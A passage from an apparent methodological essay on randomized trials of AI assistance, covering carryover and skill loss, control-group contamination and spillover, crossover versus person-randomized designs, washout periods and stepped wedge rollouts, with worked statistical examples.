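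*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) did give participants a second coding task. It randomly assigned 54 computing students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a restricted chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines. Students with the agent built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their game using only the restricted chatbot. If anything, the students who had used the agent did slightly better.

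Balepur and colleagues attribute the advantage to the better code these students started with. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. But that comparison is no longer randomized, and students who produced a mediocre game with an agent's help may have been less able or less careful than students who produced an equally good one mostly by hand. The randomized comparison shows only that the agent reduced understanding without reducing performance on the next task. It cannot show how either group would have done after fully unaided practice, because even the comparison group had some AI help.

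In trials where developers keep working on the same project, an unaided task may involve changing code that an AI wrote earlier. The time it takes then depends on the quality of that code and how well the developer understands it, as well as on the developer's general skill. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a two-phase experiment mostly with professional developers, found no clear evidence that AI-assisted code was quicker to develop further without AI, and no sign that it was harder to maintain.

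Evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted practice improved more slowly, unless they were linked to the rosters of two major programming competitions. The stronger programmers may have used AI in ways that helped them learn. But people who were already losing interest might also have turned to AI more often. Codeforces also does not enforce a ban on AI, so performance there is an imperfect measure of unaided skill.

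### Customer support during AI outages

Unlike METR's developers, customer-support workers cannot avoid unaided work when their AI breaks down. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used such outages to study 5,172 workers who answered technical questions by text chat for a business software company. The AI, trained on the company's past chats with extra weight on those of the best workers, suggested replies. The company gave workers access at different times, so the researchers could compare changes among those who had the AI with changes among those who did not have it yet. AI raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15%.

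The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Before workers had the AI, a chat took 43 minutes on average. Once they had it, chats were about 10% to 15% shorter when it was working and, surprisingly, about 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Workers were only slightly faster than their original speed in outages a month after they got the AI, but clearly faster in outages after three months. This improvement during outages appeared only among workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start.

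Using the midpoints of these ranges, a chat took about 38 minutes with the AI and 34 minutes during an outage. In a trial that randomly switched the AI on and off for these workers, the AI would have appeared to add over 3 minutes to each chat, even though adopting it had shortened chats by about 5 minutes. If the outage estimates are right, workers learned enough from the AI to reverse the sign of the difference between chats with and without it in the same period.

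The estimates are too weak to settle whether workers learned from the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that outages were rare, the figures are noisy, and customers may have had different problems during outages. They also could not see whether workers solved the problem in each chat, so some of the shorter chats might have been worse. Workers chose whether to follow the AI's suggestions, and those who did might have improved faster anyway. Still, the effect grew with exposure, as it would if workers were learning, and the results are hard to reconcile with a large loss of unaided speed.

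The conditions favoured learning. Even in normal periods, the AI made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and workers followed only 38% of the suggestions it did make. They therefore still wrote many replies themselves, and they could see how customers reacted to the AI's wording. A programmer who hands a whole task to an agent gets much less practice.

In some office work, using AI may have little effect on how well people later work without it. Shen and Tamkin describe two experiments in which AI improved people's work while they had it but not the work they did alone afterwards, and neither showed a loss of skill. In one, people wrote emails and performance reviews, and in the other, consultants did data science.

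### How much carryover would change METR's estimates

None of these studies measured experienced developers on code they know well, so they do not supply a correction for METR's trials. It is possible, however, to calculate how much carryover it would take to change the conclusions. Write T(a,h) for the time a task takes, with a and h as defined earlier. Then:

T(1,h) / T(0,0) = [T(1,h) / T(0,h)] × [T(0,h) / T(0,0)]

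The left side is the adoption effect as a ratio of times. The first bracket is the ratio that a task-randomized trial measures among regular users. The second is the factor by which past AI use changes unaided time, which is above 1 if users lose skill and below 1 if they learn. The table applies the formula to METR's late-2025 estimates, ignoring selection and treating the participants as regular users throughout.

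| Unaided time compared with never having used AI | Adoption effect, returning developers | Adoption effect, new developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 26% less time | 14% less time |
| The same | 18% less | 4% less |
| 10% longer | 10% less | 6% more |
| 20% longer | 2% less | 15% more |

Carryover would have to make unaided work take 22% longer to account for the returning developers' entire saving, but only about 4% longer to account for the new developers'. For the ten returning developers, chance is a bigger problem than a 10% change in unaided speed, since their interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. A larger trial would narrow that interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about carryover.

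The same calculation limits how far skill loss could explain the change between METR's two trials. Skill loss alone could turn a 19% slowdown into an 18% saving only if it made unaided work take 45% longer (1.19 ÷ 0.82 = 1.45) in less than a year. That is hard to believe of developers with a median of ten years' experience. Better tools, more skill in using them, and chance probably account for most of the change, although a skill loss of 5% or 10% could easily have gone undetected.

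## Keeping AI and its products out of the control group

Besides carryover, researchers have to deal with control participants who use AI against the rules (contamination of access) or benefit from someone else's use (spillover). Both usually make the AI look less useful than it is. Researchers can correct for forbidden use fairly well if they know how common it was. Spillover is harder to detect and correct for.

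### How AI reaches control participants

In a trial that lasts several days, a control participant can go home and ask a chatbot. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts who had run uplift studies and list this problem, among others, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that longer and more realistic studies give participants more chances to use AI or share its products, while short, tightly controlled ones reveal less about how people use AI in practice.

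Participants can also use AI without meaning to. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies are building AI into search engines and that people use it to write web pages. A control participant limited to "internet search only" could therefore read an AI's answer before opening any website. This breaks the rules if the researchers defined the unaided condition as the internet before chatbots, but not if they defined it as the tools most people have today.

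In *Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions*, Mata, Meyer and Page (2026) looked for both contamination of access and spillover in an introductory chemistry course at Georgia State University. A chatbot texted some students about three times a week with reminders, study support and practice quizzes. Control students could have the chatbot if they asked, but none of the more than 400 did over two semesters.

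A survey in one lecture section suggested that the chatbot's output had spread anyway. Among respondents who had the chatbot, 17 (30%) said they had shared its messages, or information from them, with classmates. Only five control respondents (10%) knew that the chatbot existed, and one reported receiving anything from it. Other control students may have received tips without knowing they came from the chatbot, or the sharing may have been mostly among students who already had it. If students shared equally with both groups, Mata and colleagues estimate a spillover rate of about 15%. Asking only control participants whether they received AI help could miss most of the spillover, so researchers should also ask the AI group what they passed on.

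### Controls who give up or try harder

Participants nearly always know whether they have the AI, so some controls become discouraged and others try harder. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls these reactions "resentful demoralization" and "compensatory rivalry". Suppose people would normally average 60 points unaided and 70 with the AI. If discouraged controls average 57, the trial shows a benefit of 13 points instead of 10. If competitive controls average 63, it shows 7. Neither error would be visible in usage logs, because no control participant used the AI.

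People who get the AI may also change their effort because of what they expect it to do. Some of Paskov's interviewees suggested hiding the conditions from graders, but this only prevents biased grading.

The guidelines recommend recording active time, idle time and revisions in both groups. Comparing the two groups is hard to interpret, since people with AI may finish sooner just because the tool is fast. Comparing each control participant's effort with their effort on a similar task before they learned their assignment would be more informative. Promising controls access to the AI after the trial, which the guidelines suggest for ethical reasons, might also reduce resentment. At Georgia State, instructors did not mention the chatbot in class, so control students who had not heard of it could not resent being without it. But most trials have to tell participants about the AI when asking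 for their consent.

### Correcting for forbidden use

Suppose an AI adds 10 points to the score of anyone who uses it. If 90% of the AI group and 25% of the control group use it, the averages rise by 9 and 2.5 points, and the trial shows a difference of only 6.5. Dividing this by the gap in use recovers the full effect:

effect of use = difference between groups / gap in use = 6.5 / (0.90 − 0.25) = 10

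The margin of error needs the same division, so a margin of 3 points becomes 4.6.

The correction can be large. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese hospital that offered a random half of some doctors' patients a medical chatbot to use before their appointment. The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. But patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which it was offered, and patients without the offer could not use it. Dividing 4.6 by 0.171 gives a reduction of about 27 percentage points from using the chatbot.

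This calculation assumes that assignment affects results only through AI use, so controls who give up or try harder would distort the answer. It also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what their assignment encourages, for example by using AI only because the researchers forbade it. Even then, the 10 points describe only the people whose use depended on their assignment, who are 65% of participants in the example. Another 25% would use AI in either group and 10% in neither, and AI might help them more or less. At the hospital, younger, male and employed patients and first-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot, so the 27-point effect may not apply to everyone else.

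Researchers also have to measure use correctly. If only 10% of controls report using AI when 25% did, the gap in use between the groups appears to be 80 points instead of 65, and the corrected effect is 8.1 instead of 10. The estimate also depends on what counts as use. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) describes a trial in an MBA course that assigned students to talk to an AI tool before certain class discussions. In each session, 92% to 99% of the assigned students submitted at least one conversation, but only 38% to 67% had one that lasted ten minutes or more. Dividing the effect of assignment by the share with long conversations, rather than the share with any conversation, could make the effect of use look about twice as large. That would be an overestimate if short conversations also had an effect.

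Spillover makes the calculation wrong even when the usage data are perfect. Suppose people in the AI group share AI-written templates, which add 2 points to the scores of the 75% of controls who do not use AI themselves. The control average rises by another 1.5 points, and the difference between the groups falls from 6.5 to 5. The gap in use is still 65 points, so the corrected effect is 5 / 0.65 = 7.7, well below the true 10. Researchers would need a separate estimate of the spillover to correct for this.

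### Preventing and detecting forbidden use

Paskov's interviewees suggested giving control participants restricted laptops or blocking AI sites on the network. These measures stop accidental and casual use, but not use on a personal phone or at home. Blocking too much can also make the unaided condition unrealistic. For example, if researchers block every search engine that includes AI answers, control participants may lose the ordinary search they were supposed to have.

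Usage logs, browser extensions and screen recordings can show who used AI against the trial's rules, but only on the devices and programs they cover. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes a trial of Microsoft's AI assistant for office software in which most workers could also use other AI tools, such as ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding Copilot to any other AI tools workers were using, and records of Copilot use alone could not show how much they used those other tools.

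Researchers can offer an "amnesty" after the study, letting participants admit without penalty that they used AI on personal devices. Mata and colleagues did something similar when they told students it was fine to have shared the chatbot's messages. This still depends on participants remembering what they did and trusting that they won't be penalized. It is best to announce the amnesty after the last task, because participants who know in advance that they can confess without losing pay have less reason to follow the rules.

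A bonus for good performance encourages people to work as hard as they would in real life, but it also gives controls a reason to cheat. Several of Paskov's interviewees preferred using incentives to encourage compliance over relying only on monitoring. For example, researchers could pay a bonus for following the rules, though without some monitoring this would also reward people who hide violations. McCaslin and colleagues add that some participants break the rules through carelessness or because nobody explained them clearly, which better instructions could prevent.

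People who already know each other, such as employees of one organization, are more likely to help each other. Researchers can also keep the two groups from meeting by recruiting them from different places or scheduling them at different times. But a group tested later may differ for other reasons, such as a change in the AI model, and people who have finished can still describe the task to those who have not started.

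Another kind of staggered schedule gives everyone the AI at some point. In the MBA trial, each of the 759 students could use the tool before only two of ten class discussions, chosen at random. Students waiting for their turn may have less reason to cheat or feel resentful. But after their turn, students work without the tool again, so carryover can affect the comparison, and they can also share what they learned.

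### Why dropping violators can add bias

Some of Paskov's interviewees suggested removing control participants who used AI. But these participants may differ from the rest. Some people in the AI group would also have broken the rules if they had been controls, and because nobody knows who they are, they stay in the analysis.

The next table continues the example in which 90% of the AI group and 25% of controls use AI. Both groups would average 60 without it, so the AI group averages 69. If no controls used AI, the difference between the groups would be 9 points.

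| Controls who break the rules | Their average without AI | Other controls' average | Difference with everyone included | Difference after dropping violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the rest | 48 | 64 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Similar to the rest | 60 | 60 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Stronger than the rest | 72 | 56 | 6.5 | 13 |

Dropping control participants who used AI gives the right answer only if they are similar to the other controls. Dropping them makes the underestimate worse if they turned to a chatbot because they were struggling, and turns it into an overestimate if they are the most capable participants.

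The guidelines therefore recommend that the main analysis keep everyone in their assigned group, and that researchers estimate the effect of AI use as a check. Researchers who exclude people should set the rules before collecting data and report the results with and without the exclusions. Records of violations are still useful because researchers can use them to calculate the difference in AI use between the groups, which the correction requires.

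### Assigning whole classes or teams

Researchers can limit spillover by assigning whole groups to one condition, as Bastani and colleagues did with school classes in Turkey. Either everyone in a class has the AI or nobody does, so sharing among classmates doesn't affect the comparison, though students can still share with other classes.

The cost is a larger sample. Students in one class have the same teacher and often similar backgrounds, so 20 students from one class provide less information than 20 from different classes. If each group has m members and r is the correlation between members' results, the required number of people increases by a factor of

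1 + (m − 1)r

Individual assignment with some contamination also needs a larger sample. If the trial loses a fraction c of the true effect to dilution, the measured effect is 1 − c times its true size. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it increases by a factor of

1 / (1 − c)²

Suppose a trial would need 400 people with individual assignment and no dilution. With 20% dilution, it would need 1.56 times as many, or 625. Assigning whole classes of 20, with a within-class correlation of 0.05, would take 1.95 times as many, or 780 people in 39 classes. Individual assignment needs fewer people, but dilution would make a true effect of 10 points appear as 8.

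The balance depends on the size of the groups and how similar their members are. The last column of the table shows the level of dilution above which individual assignment needs more people than group assignment, assuming group assignment prevents all dilution.

| Group size | Correlation within groups | Sample needed with group assignment | Dilution at which the two designs need equal samples |
|---|---|---|---|
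| 5 | 0.05 | 1.20 times as many people | 9% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 41% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 3.40 | 46% |

Small teams are therefore good candidates for group assignment, because keeping them together costs little and their members probably share a lot of work.

Mata and colleagues made this comparison for the chemistry course, where students also met in laboratory classes of about 25. They calculated the smallest effect that a full trial would have an 80% chance of detecting. It was 0.25 standard deviations if they assigned whole laboratory classes and 0.13 if they assigned individual students without contamination. The figure for individual assignment rose to 0.14 with 10% contamination and 0.19 with 30%. Individual assignment could detect smaller effects than class assignment unless contamination reached about half of the control group. The calculation was cautious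 because it counted a student who heard a tip from a classmate as having full access to the chatbot.

But even when a trial detects an effect despite contamination, it can understate the effect's size. With 30% contamination, a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations would appear as 0.14. If a decision depends on whether the effect is large enough to justify the cost, an undiluted estimate may be worth the larger sample it requires.

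Group assignment also doesn't stop people from using chatbots at home. If the 90% and 25% rates of use in the earlier example came from people's access to public chatbots, assigning whole classes would leave the effect diluted by 35%. The trial would then need about 4.6 times as many people as an ideal one (2.37 for the dilution times 1.95 for assigning by class). Many uplift studies are also too small for group assignment. The median study that Paskov's interviewees discussed had 110 participants, enough for only five or six groups of 20. Chance differences between so few groups could easily hide the AI's effect.

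Researchers who assign whole groups must also account for the groups in their analysis. If they treat the results of 780 students in 39 classes as independent, they will report a margin of error that is too small.

### Varying the share of AI users

To measure spillover, researchers can randomly vary how many people in each team have the AI, for example by giving it to nobody in some teams and to half the members of others. People without AI in the mixed teams can get help from colleagues who have it, so comparing their results with those of people in the AI-free teams gives an estimate of the spillover. Comparing people with and without AI in the same mixed team measures only the benefit of having the AI beyond what the others gain through spillover.

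Chen and colleagues used this design at the hospital. They offered the chatbot to half of the online-booked patients of 117 randomly chosen doctors, and to none of the patients of 62 others. If doctors changed their habits after seeing patients who had consulted the chatbot, they would also have treated their other patients differently. The study found no sign of this. Patients who weren't offered the chatbot had similar rates of prescriptions and diagnostic tests in both groups of doctors. Between 21% and 22% of their visits included a test in both groups, compared with 24.7% among patients who were offered the chatbot.

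This is good evidence that spillover did not greatly distort the trial's main comparison, but the doctors' exposure was low. Half the patients received the offer and 17.1% of those used it, so fewer than 9% of these doctors' visits involved a patient who had used the chatbot. Doctors might change their habits if most of their patients used it. The evidence on spillover also depends on differences among 179 doctors, so it is less precise than nearly 12,000 visits might suggest. It does not show how much spillover to expect among colleagues who exchange files and advice every day.

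Workplace trials may lack the random variation needed to measure spillover. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a trial with 66 firms, each firm decided how many AI licences would be randomly assigned and which workers could take part. Some firms chose a single department, and others drew workers from across the company. Workers with many AI-using colleagues might therefore differ from those with few because of the firm's choices, so comparing the two groups would not isolate spillover.

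When the share of users is not random, researchers can check whether the result changes if they leave out the controls with the closest ties to AI users. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), an observational study of researchers in the social and behavioural sciences, did this using co-author connections. After leaving out comparison authors who had been connected to future AI users before those users adopted AI, it estimated that AI-assisted writing raised productivity by about 20% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 81% in 2025. Leaving out comparison authors with such a connection at any time gave estimates of 25%, 51% and 88%. Spillover that helped the comparison authors could explain the larger estimates, but well-connected authors may also differ in productivity for other reasons. Connections from before the AI arrived are safer to use for this check because AI use cannot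 have influenced them.

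## Choosing whether one person works in both conditions

Randomizing each person to a single condition largely avoids carryover, but one group may happen to contain more talented people, so the result has a larger random error than if everyone worked in both conditions. Researchers have to weigh that error against the possible bias from carryover, and they can estimate both before recruiting anyone.

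### The gain in precision

Suppose N people do m tasks each and use the AI on half of all the tasks. Let s be the standard deviation of single-task results, and r the correlation between two results from the same person. If r is 0, a person's result on one task doesn't help predict their result on another. If r is close to 1, the same people do best on every task.

The estimated effect is the average result with the AI minus the average result without it. Its variance depends on the type of trial:

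Everyone works in both conditions: 4s²(1 − r) / (Nm)

Each person works in one condition: 4s²[1 + (m − 1)r] / (Nm)

When everyone works in both conditions, a talented person raises both averages equally, so talent cancels out of the difference and a higher r makes the estimate more precise. When each person works in only one condition, a talented person raises only that condition's average, and does so on all m tasks, so a higher r makes the estimate less precise.

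If 40 people do 15 tasks each, with s = 20 points and r = 0.2, and everyone works in both conditions, the variance is 4 × 400 × 0.8 / 600 = 2.13 and the standard error, its square root, is about 1.5 points. If each person works in only one condition, the variance is 4 × 400 × 3.8 / 600 = 10.13 and the standard error is about 3.2 points. The person-randomized trial would need 10.13 / 2.13 = 4.75 times as many people, or 190 instead of 40, to be equally precise.

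Giving each person more tasks would not close this gap. With 40 people, the standard error in the person-randomized trial cannot fall below 2.8 points, however many tasks they do, because extra tasks only measure the same people more precisely and don't add people to the sample.

The number of people needed depends heavily on r. With r = 0.7, the person-randomized trial in the example would need 36 times as many people, but with r = 0.05 it would need only 1.8 times as many. In *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues analysed 35 crossover experiments in software engineering and estimated a typical correlation of 0.2 to 0.3. They had expected a higher one, because programmers are thought to differ widely in skill, and they cite a figure of 0.7 for people who take the same kind of test twice. They suspect that brief training or unrealistically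 simple tasks kept the correlations low. They also show that estimates of r from small experiments vary widely, so a pilot with a dozen people won't estimate it reliably.

When a person's results on different tasks are uncorrelated (r = 0), a crossover trial needs half as many people as a trial with separate groups, because each person does two tasks instead of one. It needs 64 people instead of 128 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. If people in the separate groups also did two tasks each, the crossover would have no advantage.

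### How carryover biases a crossover trial

Let E be the AI's effect on people who have not used it before, and let L be the carryover that AI use leaves in later unaided work. Let P be the change that practice or fatigue causes between the two periods, and assume that unaided work leaves no carryover of its own. The difference between a person's AI-assisted and unaided results then depends on the order:

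AI first: E − P − L

Unaided first: E + P

If half the participants follow each order, the average is E − L/2. Practice and fatigue cancel, but half the carryover remains because half the participants worked unaided after using the AI.

The running example, with an effect of 10 points and learning worth 6 points, confirms this. P is zero here for simplicity.

| Order | First period | Second period | With AI minus unaided |
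|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 70 with AI | 66 unaided | 4 |
| Unaided first | 60 unaided | 70 with AI | 10 |
| Average | | | 7 |

The trial's estimated effect would be 7 points rather than 10. If AI use had instead lowered later unaided scores by 5 points, the estimate would be 12.5 points.

Unaided work can also raise later AI-assisted scores. If it raises them by U points, the bias becomes (U − L)/2. Carryover from learning therefore biases a crossover trial unless both kinds of work raise later scores by the same amount.

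Randomizing by task can nearly double the bias. If people learn from their first few AI-assisted tasks, that learning will raise almost all of their unaided results by 6 points. The estimated effect will then be close to 4 points, unless the learning also improves their AI-assisted work.

### When the bias outweighs the gain

Statisticians often combine the two kinds of error in the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the example with 40 people, the person-randomized trial has a mean squared error of 10.13, all of it variance. For a trial in which everyone works in both conditions, it is 2.13 plus the squared bias. The two are equal when the squared bias is 8, which is a bias of about 2.8 points. If carryover causes a larger bias, the person-randomized trial will usually give an estimate closer to the true effect.

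Subtracting one variance formula from the other gives a general rule:

break-even bias = 2s√(r/N)

The amount of carryover a trial can tolerate depends on the number of people but not on the number of tasks. Recruiting more people reduces random error but not bias, so larger trials can tolerate less carryover. The table keeps the other values from the example.

| People | Standard error, both conditions | Standard error, one condition | Break-even bias | Carryover that causes this bias in a crossover |
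|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 160 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Judging by the education experiments, carryover after a single session could be about 10 points in either direction. That would bias a crossover trial by 5 points, so a person-randomized trial would be better with 40 people. With 10 people, a crossover would be better, but neither trial would be precise enough to measure a 10-point effect well.

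Mean squared error is a lenient standard because it counts unknown bias the same as random error of known size. With 40 people and a bias at the break-even point of 2.8 points, the crossover's 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about half the time, and researchers could not tell this from the results. Even a bias of 1 point would reduce the coverage to 89%. Researchers who need coverage close to the stated 95% should therefore switch to a person-randomized trial well before the bias reaches 2.8 points.

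Software researchers have often used crossovers without making this comparison. Vegas, Apa and Juristo, in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, found that crossovers made up 68 of 124 experiments with human participants published in leading journals and conferences from 2012 to 2014. None of the 38 crossover papers they assessed accounted for carryover in the experiment's design. Under their guidelines, researchers can assign each person to one condition, include carryover in the design and analysis, or leave it out and discuss the threat openly.

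Researchers need to plan for carryover because later analysis can't reliably correct for it. The statistician Stephen Senn argues in *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?* that the usual statistical models are not guaranteed to protect against appreciable carryover, so researchers should be able to defend the assumption that no important carryover occurred. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, he concludes that "adequate washout is the only defence". In a trial of AI assistance, washout can protect only against effects that fade.

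### What a pause can remove

Radiology researchers often show the same scans to the same readers twice, once with AI and once without. A reader who remembers a scan from the first session may do better in the second, with or without AI. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing detection software for radiology, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least four weeks between such sessions "to avoid memory bias". The FDA asks developers who use a different interval to support it with data.

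Many researchers have used shorter pauses. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which memory could have affected the results. In the 46 that reported a pause, it ranged from 1 to 730 days, and 27 of the pauses were shorter than four weeks. The median was 14 days, counting six experiments with no pause. Pauses also vary in research on AI. Most of the studies covered by the systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* had pauses of between one week and six months.

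The evidence on memory supports a pause of several weeks between conditions. Haygood and colleagues cite studies in which readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. For non-medical pictures, recognition fell sharply over the first month, but people could still remember some a year later.

However, readers can forget particular scans within weeks and still remember what they learned from the AI. Researchers can avoid the memory problem without a pause by using different scans in the two conditions. Most programming and writing trials already avoid this problem because each person does each task only once.

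If the 6 points of learning in the running example fade by half every week, a four-week pause would shrink the bias in the crossover from 3 points to 0.2, but only to 2.8 if the learning fades by half every year. The Middlebury students kept most of their lead for a week, which suggests that some learning takes longer than a week to fade by half.

Vegas and colleagues make a similar argument about programming methods. Someone who has practiced writing tests before code may keep thinking about tests first, even when the researchers ask for the tests last. People might eventually forget a method, but no one knows how long that would take or whether they would forget it completely. A follow-up by Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, examined 67 later crossover experiments from papers that cited the guidelines by Vegas and colleagues. Only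 three had a pause, which lasted 30 minutes in one, a day in another, and an unstated time in the third. Such pauses can relieve tiredness, but they are too short for people to forget a method.

Pauses between conditions are more promising against a temporary loss of vigilance, but only if participants work unaided during them. People who spend the pause in jobs where they use AI every day will return no more vigilant than they left. Researchers should therefore specify which AI tools participants may use during the pause, and record which ones they did use.

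When a real pause would be impractical or harmful, researchers can instead discard the first results after each switch. In a trial of AI assistance, they might ignore each person's first ten tasks after the AI is switched off. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* calls this an analytic washout and warns that it requires untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts. It also leaves less data to analyze, and it cannot work in a trial that switches between AI and no AI from one task to the next.

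### Doing the unaided work first

If everyone works unaided first and uses the AI afterwards, the AI cannot affect the unaided results. Several recent studies used this order. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, four readers judged mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six radiologists followed the same order with a two-week gap.

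The drawback is that every AI-assisted result comes from the second session. Suppose readers score 60 in the first session and would score 63 in the second through practice alone. If the AI adds 10 points, they score 73 with it, and the study reports an effect of 13 points. If they are tired or bored by the second session, the study understates the effect. A pause between sessions does not prevent either problem, because people may remember how to do the task even when they have forgotten the individual scans.

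Researchers sometimes strengthen the link between the sessions on purpose. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, readers waited four weeks and then saw their own earlier answers alongside the AI's output. The study therefore describes its results as measuring how readers revise a judgment, rather than how they read a scan with AI from the start.

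Testing people with assistance first and without it second distorts the comparison more than the opposite order does. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with software marks, then read them again without marks at least two weeks later. Both ordinary practice and anything they had learned from the marks would have improved the unaided results.

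The FDA guidance also describes a design in which the reader judges each scan unaided, then immediately sees the AI's marks and may revise the judgment. This design suits software meant to provide a second look. The FDA warns that readers get extra time with each scan and may be less careful at first because they expect help. To discourage carelessness, it suggests withholding the AI on a random share of scans and telling readers which ones only after they have made their unaided judgment.

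But this order protects only the first scan from carryover. By the tenth, the reader has compared nine judgments with the AI's output and may have learned from it. The FDA's crossover design has a similar weakness. Readers judge half the scans with AI and half without it in the first session, then swap the conditions in the second. Nine readers followed this plan in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, with at least four weeks between sessions. The swap balances the effects of practice, but readers may learn from the AI during the first session unless the unaided scans come first. If half of the readers did the whole first session unaided, their unaided results would be free of carryover from the AI.

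Adding a group that works unaided in both sessions solves the problem of a fixed order. Everyone works unaided in the first session, and the researchers then give the AI to a random half. In the example, the AI group improves from 60 to 73 and the other group from 60 to 63, so the effect is 13 − 3 = 10 points. Practice and fatigue affect both groups, and no participant works unaided after using the AI in the trial.

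This is a person-randomized trial with an unaided first period, which also makes the estimate more precise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring performance before assignment and adjusting for it. With 40 people who do half their 15 tasks in each period, subtracting each person's first-period average gives a standard error of 2.9 points. A regression that adjusts for that average, without assuming that it predicts later performance perfectly, gives about 2.7. Both are smaller than the 3.2 points from a trial that uses all 15 tasks for the comparison. The break-even bias then falls from 2.8 points to 2.2. These figures assume that people who do well unaided also tend to do well with the AI.

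In a crossover trial, measuring people again before the second period does not remove the bias in the same way, because some participants have already received the treatment by then. Senn reaches this conclusion in *The AB/BA crossover*, a review of such trials.

Participants may also quit when the conditions change. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) gives the extreme example of a website whose new version has a bug so bad that users do not return for the second period. In a trial of AI assistance, people may leave when they lose a useful tool, as METR's experience suggests. If participants start without the tool, nobody loses it halfway through, although those assigned to continue without it may still be disappointed.

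### Alternating blocks of time

A hospital or company may find it easier to switch an AI on and off for everyone by the day or week than to assign it task by task. The Polish colonoscopy centres switched theirs by date. The length of each on or off period determines how much temporary carryover gets into the comparison.

Suppose people are less vigilant for one working day after the AI is switched off and score 5 points lower that day. If the blocks last one day, this affects all of the unaided work, and the estimated effect of the AI is 5 points too high. If the blocks last a five-day week, it affects a fifth of the unaided work, and the estimate is 1 point too high. Dropping the first day of each unaided week would remove this bias but also discard a fifth of the unaided data.

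Longer blocks would reduce the bias further, but the trial would have fewer of them. A 24-week trial fits 24 one-week blocks but only six four-week blocks. With three blocks in each condition, a busy month or unusual group of patients could easily distort the result. The analysis has to account for such differences between blocks, just as it does for differences between classes or teams when researchers assign whole groups.

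Longer blocks cannot remove lasting knowledge from using the AI, because everyone in an unaided block after the first AI block has already used it. People who know the schedule might also save difficult tasks for the weeks when they have help. Researchers can limit this by fixing the order of tasks or announcing each block only when it begins.

### Staggered introduction

If an organization intends to give everyone the AI eventually, researchers can randomize when each group gets it, in a design called a stepped wedge trial. *Designing a stepped wedge trial* (Copas, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of a simpler decision aid, a scoring system for patients with chest pain. All ten hospitals began without it, then one hospital adopted it each month, in random order, until all ten had it.

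Groups switch from unaided work to the new tool and never switch back. Their unaided results come from people who have not yet used the tool, if staff do not move between hospitals or pass on what they have learned. Comparing hospitals in the same month also keeps a general trend, such as a change in the patients, from looking like an effect of the tool.

The comparison becomes weaker as the tool spreads. When the first hospital is in its ninth month with the scoring system, only one hospital still lacks it, and a month later none does. The trial therefore provides much better evidence about the first few months of use than about prolonged use. An average over all months also mixes hospitals that have just started using the tool with those that have used it for most of a year. Researchers who want the adoption effect should report results by time since introduction and keep some groups unaided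 throughout the period they want to make claims about.

Copas and colleagues also advise making each step longer than the time the intervention needs to take effect. If staff take six weeks to learn an AI tool, monthly steps would start each new group before the previous one had finished learning.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Decide which effect the trial should estimate.** For the same-period difference, assign tasks at random among regular users. The rest of this procedure is for the other two effects, which carryover can bias.

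2. **Estimate the range of plausible carryover.** For a first-use effect, work out the bias at both ends of the range. It is about half the carryover in a crossover, and up to all of it in a task-randomized trial.

3. **Compare the larger bias with 2s√(r/N).** If it is above this value, choose a person-randomized trial. If it is only slightly below, a person-randomized trial is still safer when readers will rely on the confidence interval.

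4. **If the carryover is temporary, consider a crossover with a pause.** There should be evidence for how quickly the effect fades, and participants should work unaided during the pause. Long alternating blocks are an option when the AI has to be on or off for everyone.

5. **In a person-randomized trial, begin with an unaided period for everyone.** To estimate an adoption effect, keep the control group unaided for the whole period of interest. If everyone must eventually receive the AI, stagger its introduction.

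6. **Check whether the chosen trial can answer the question with the people available.** If a person-randomized trial would be too imprecise, recruit more people or ask a narrower question. Switching to a crossover would shrink the confidence interval, but the interval would not include the uncertainty about carryover.

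## Measuring carryover and correcting the estimate

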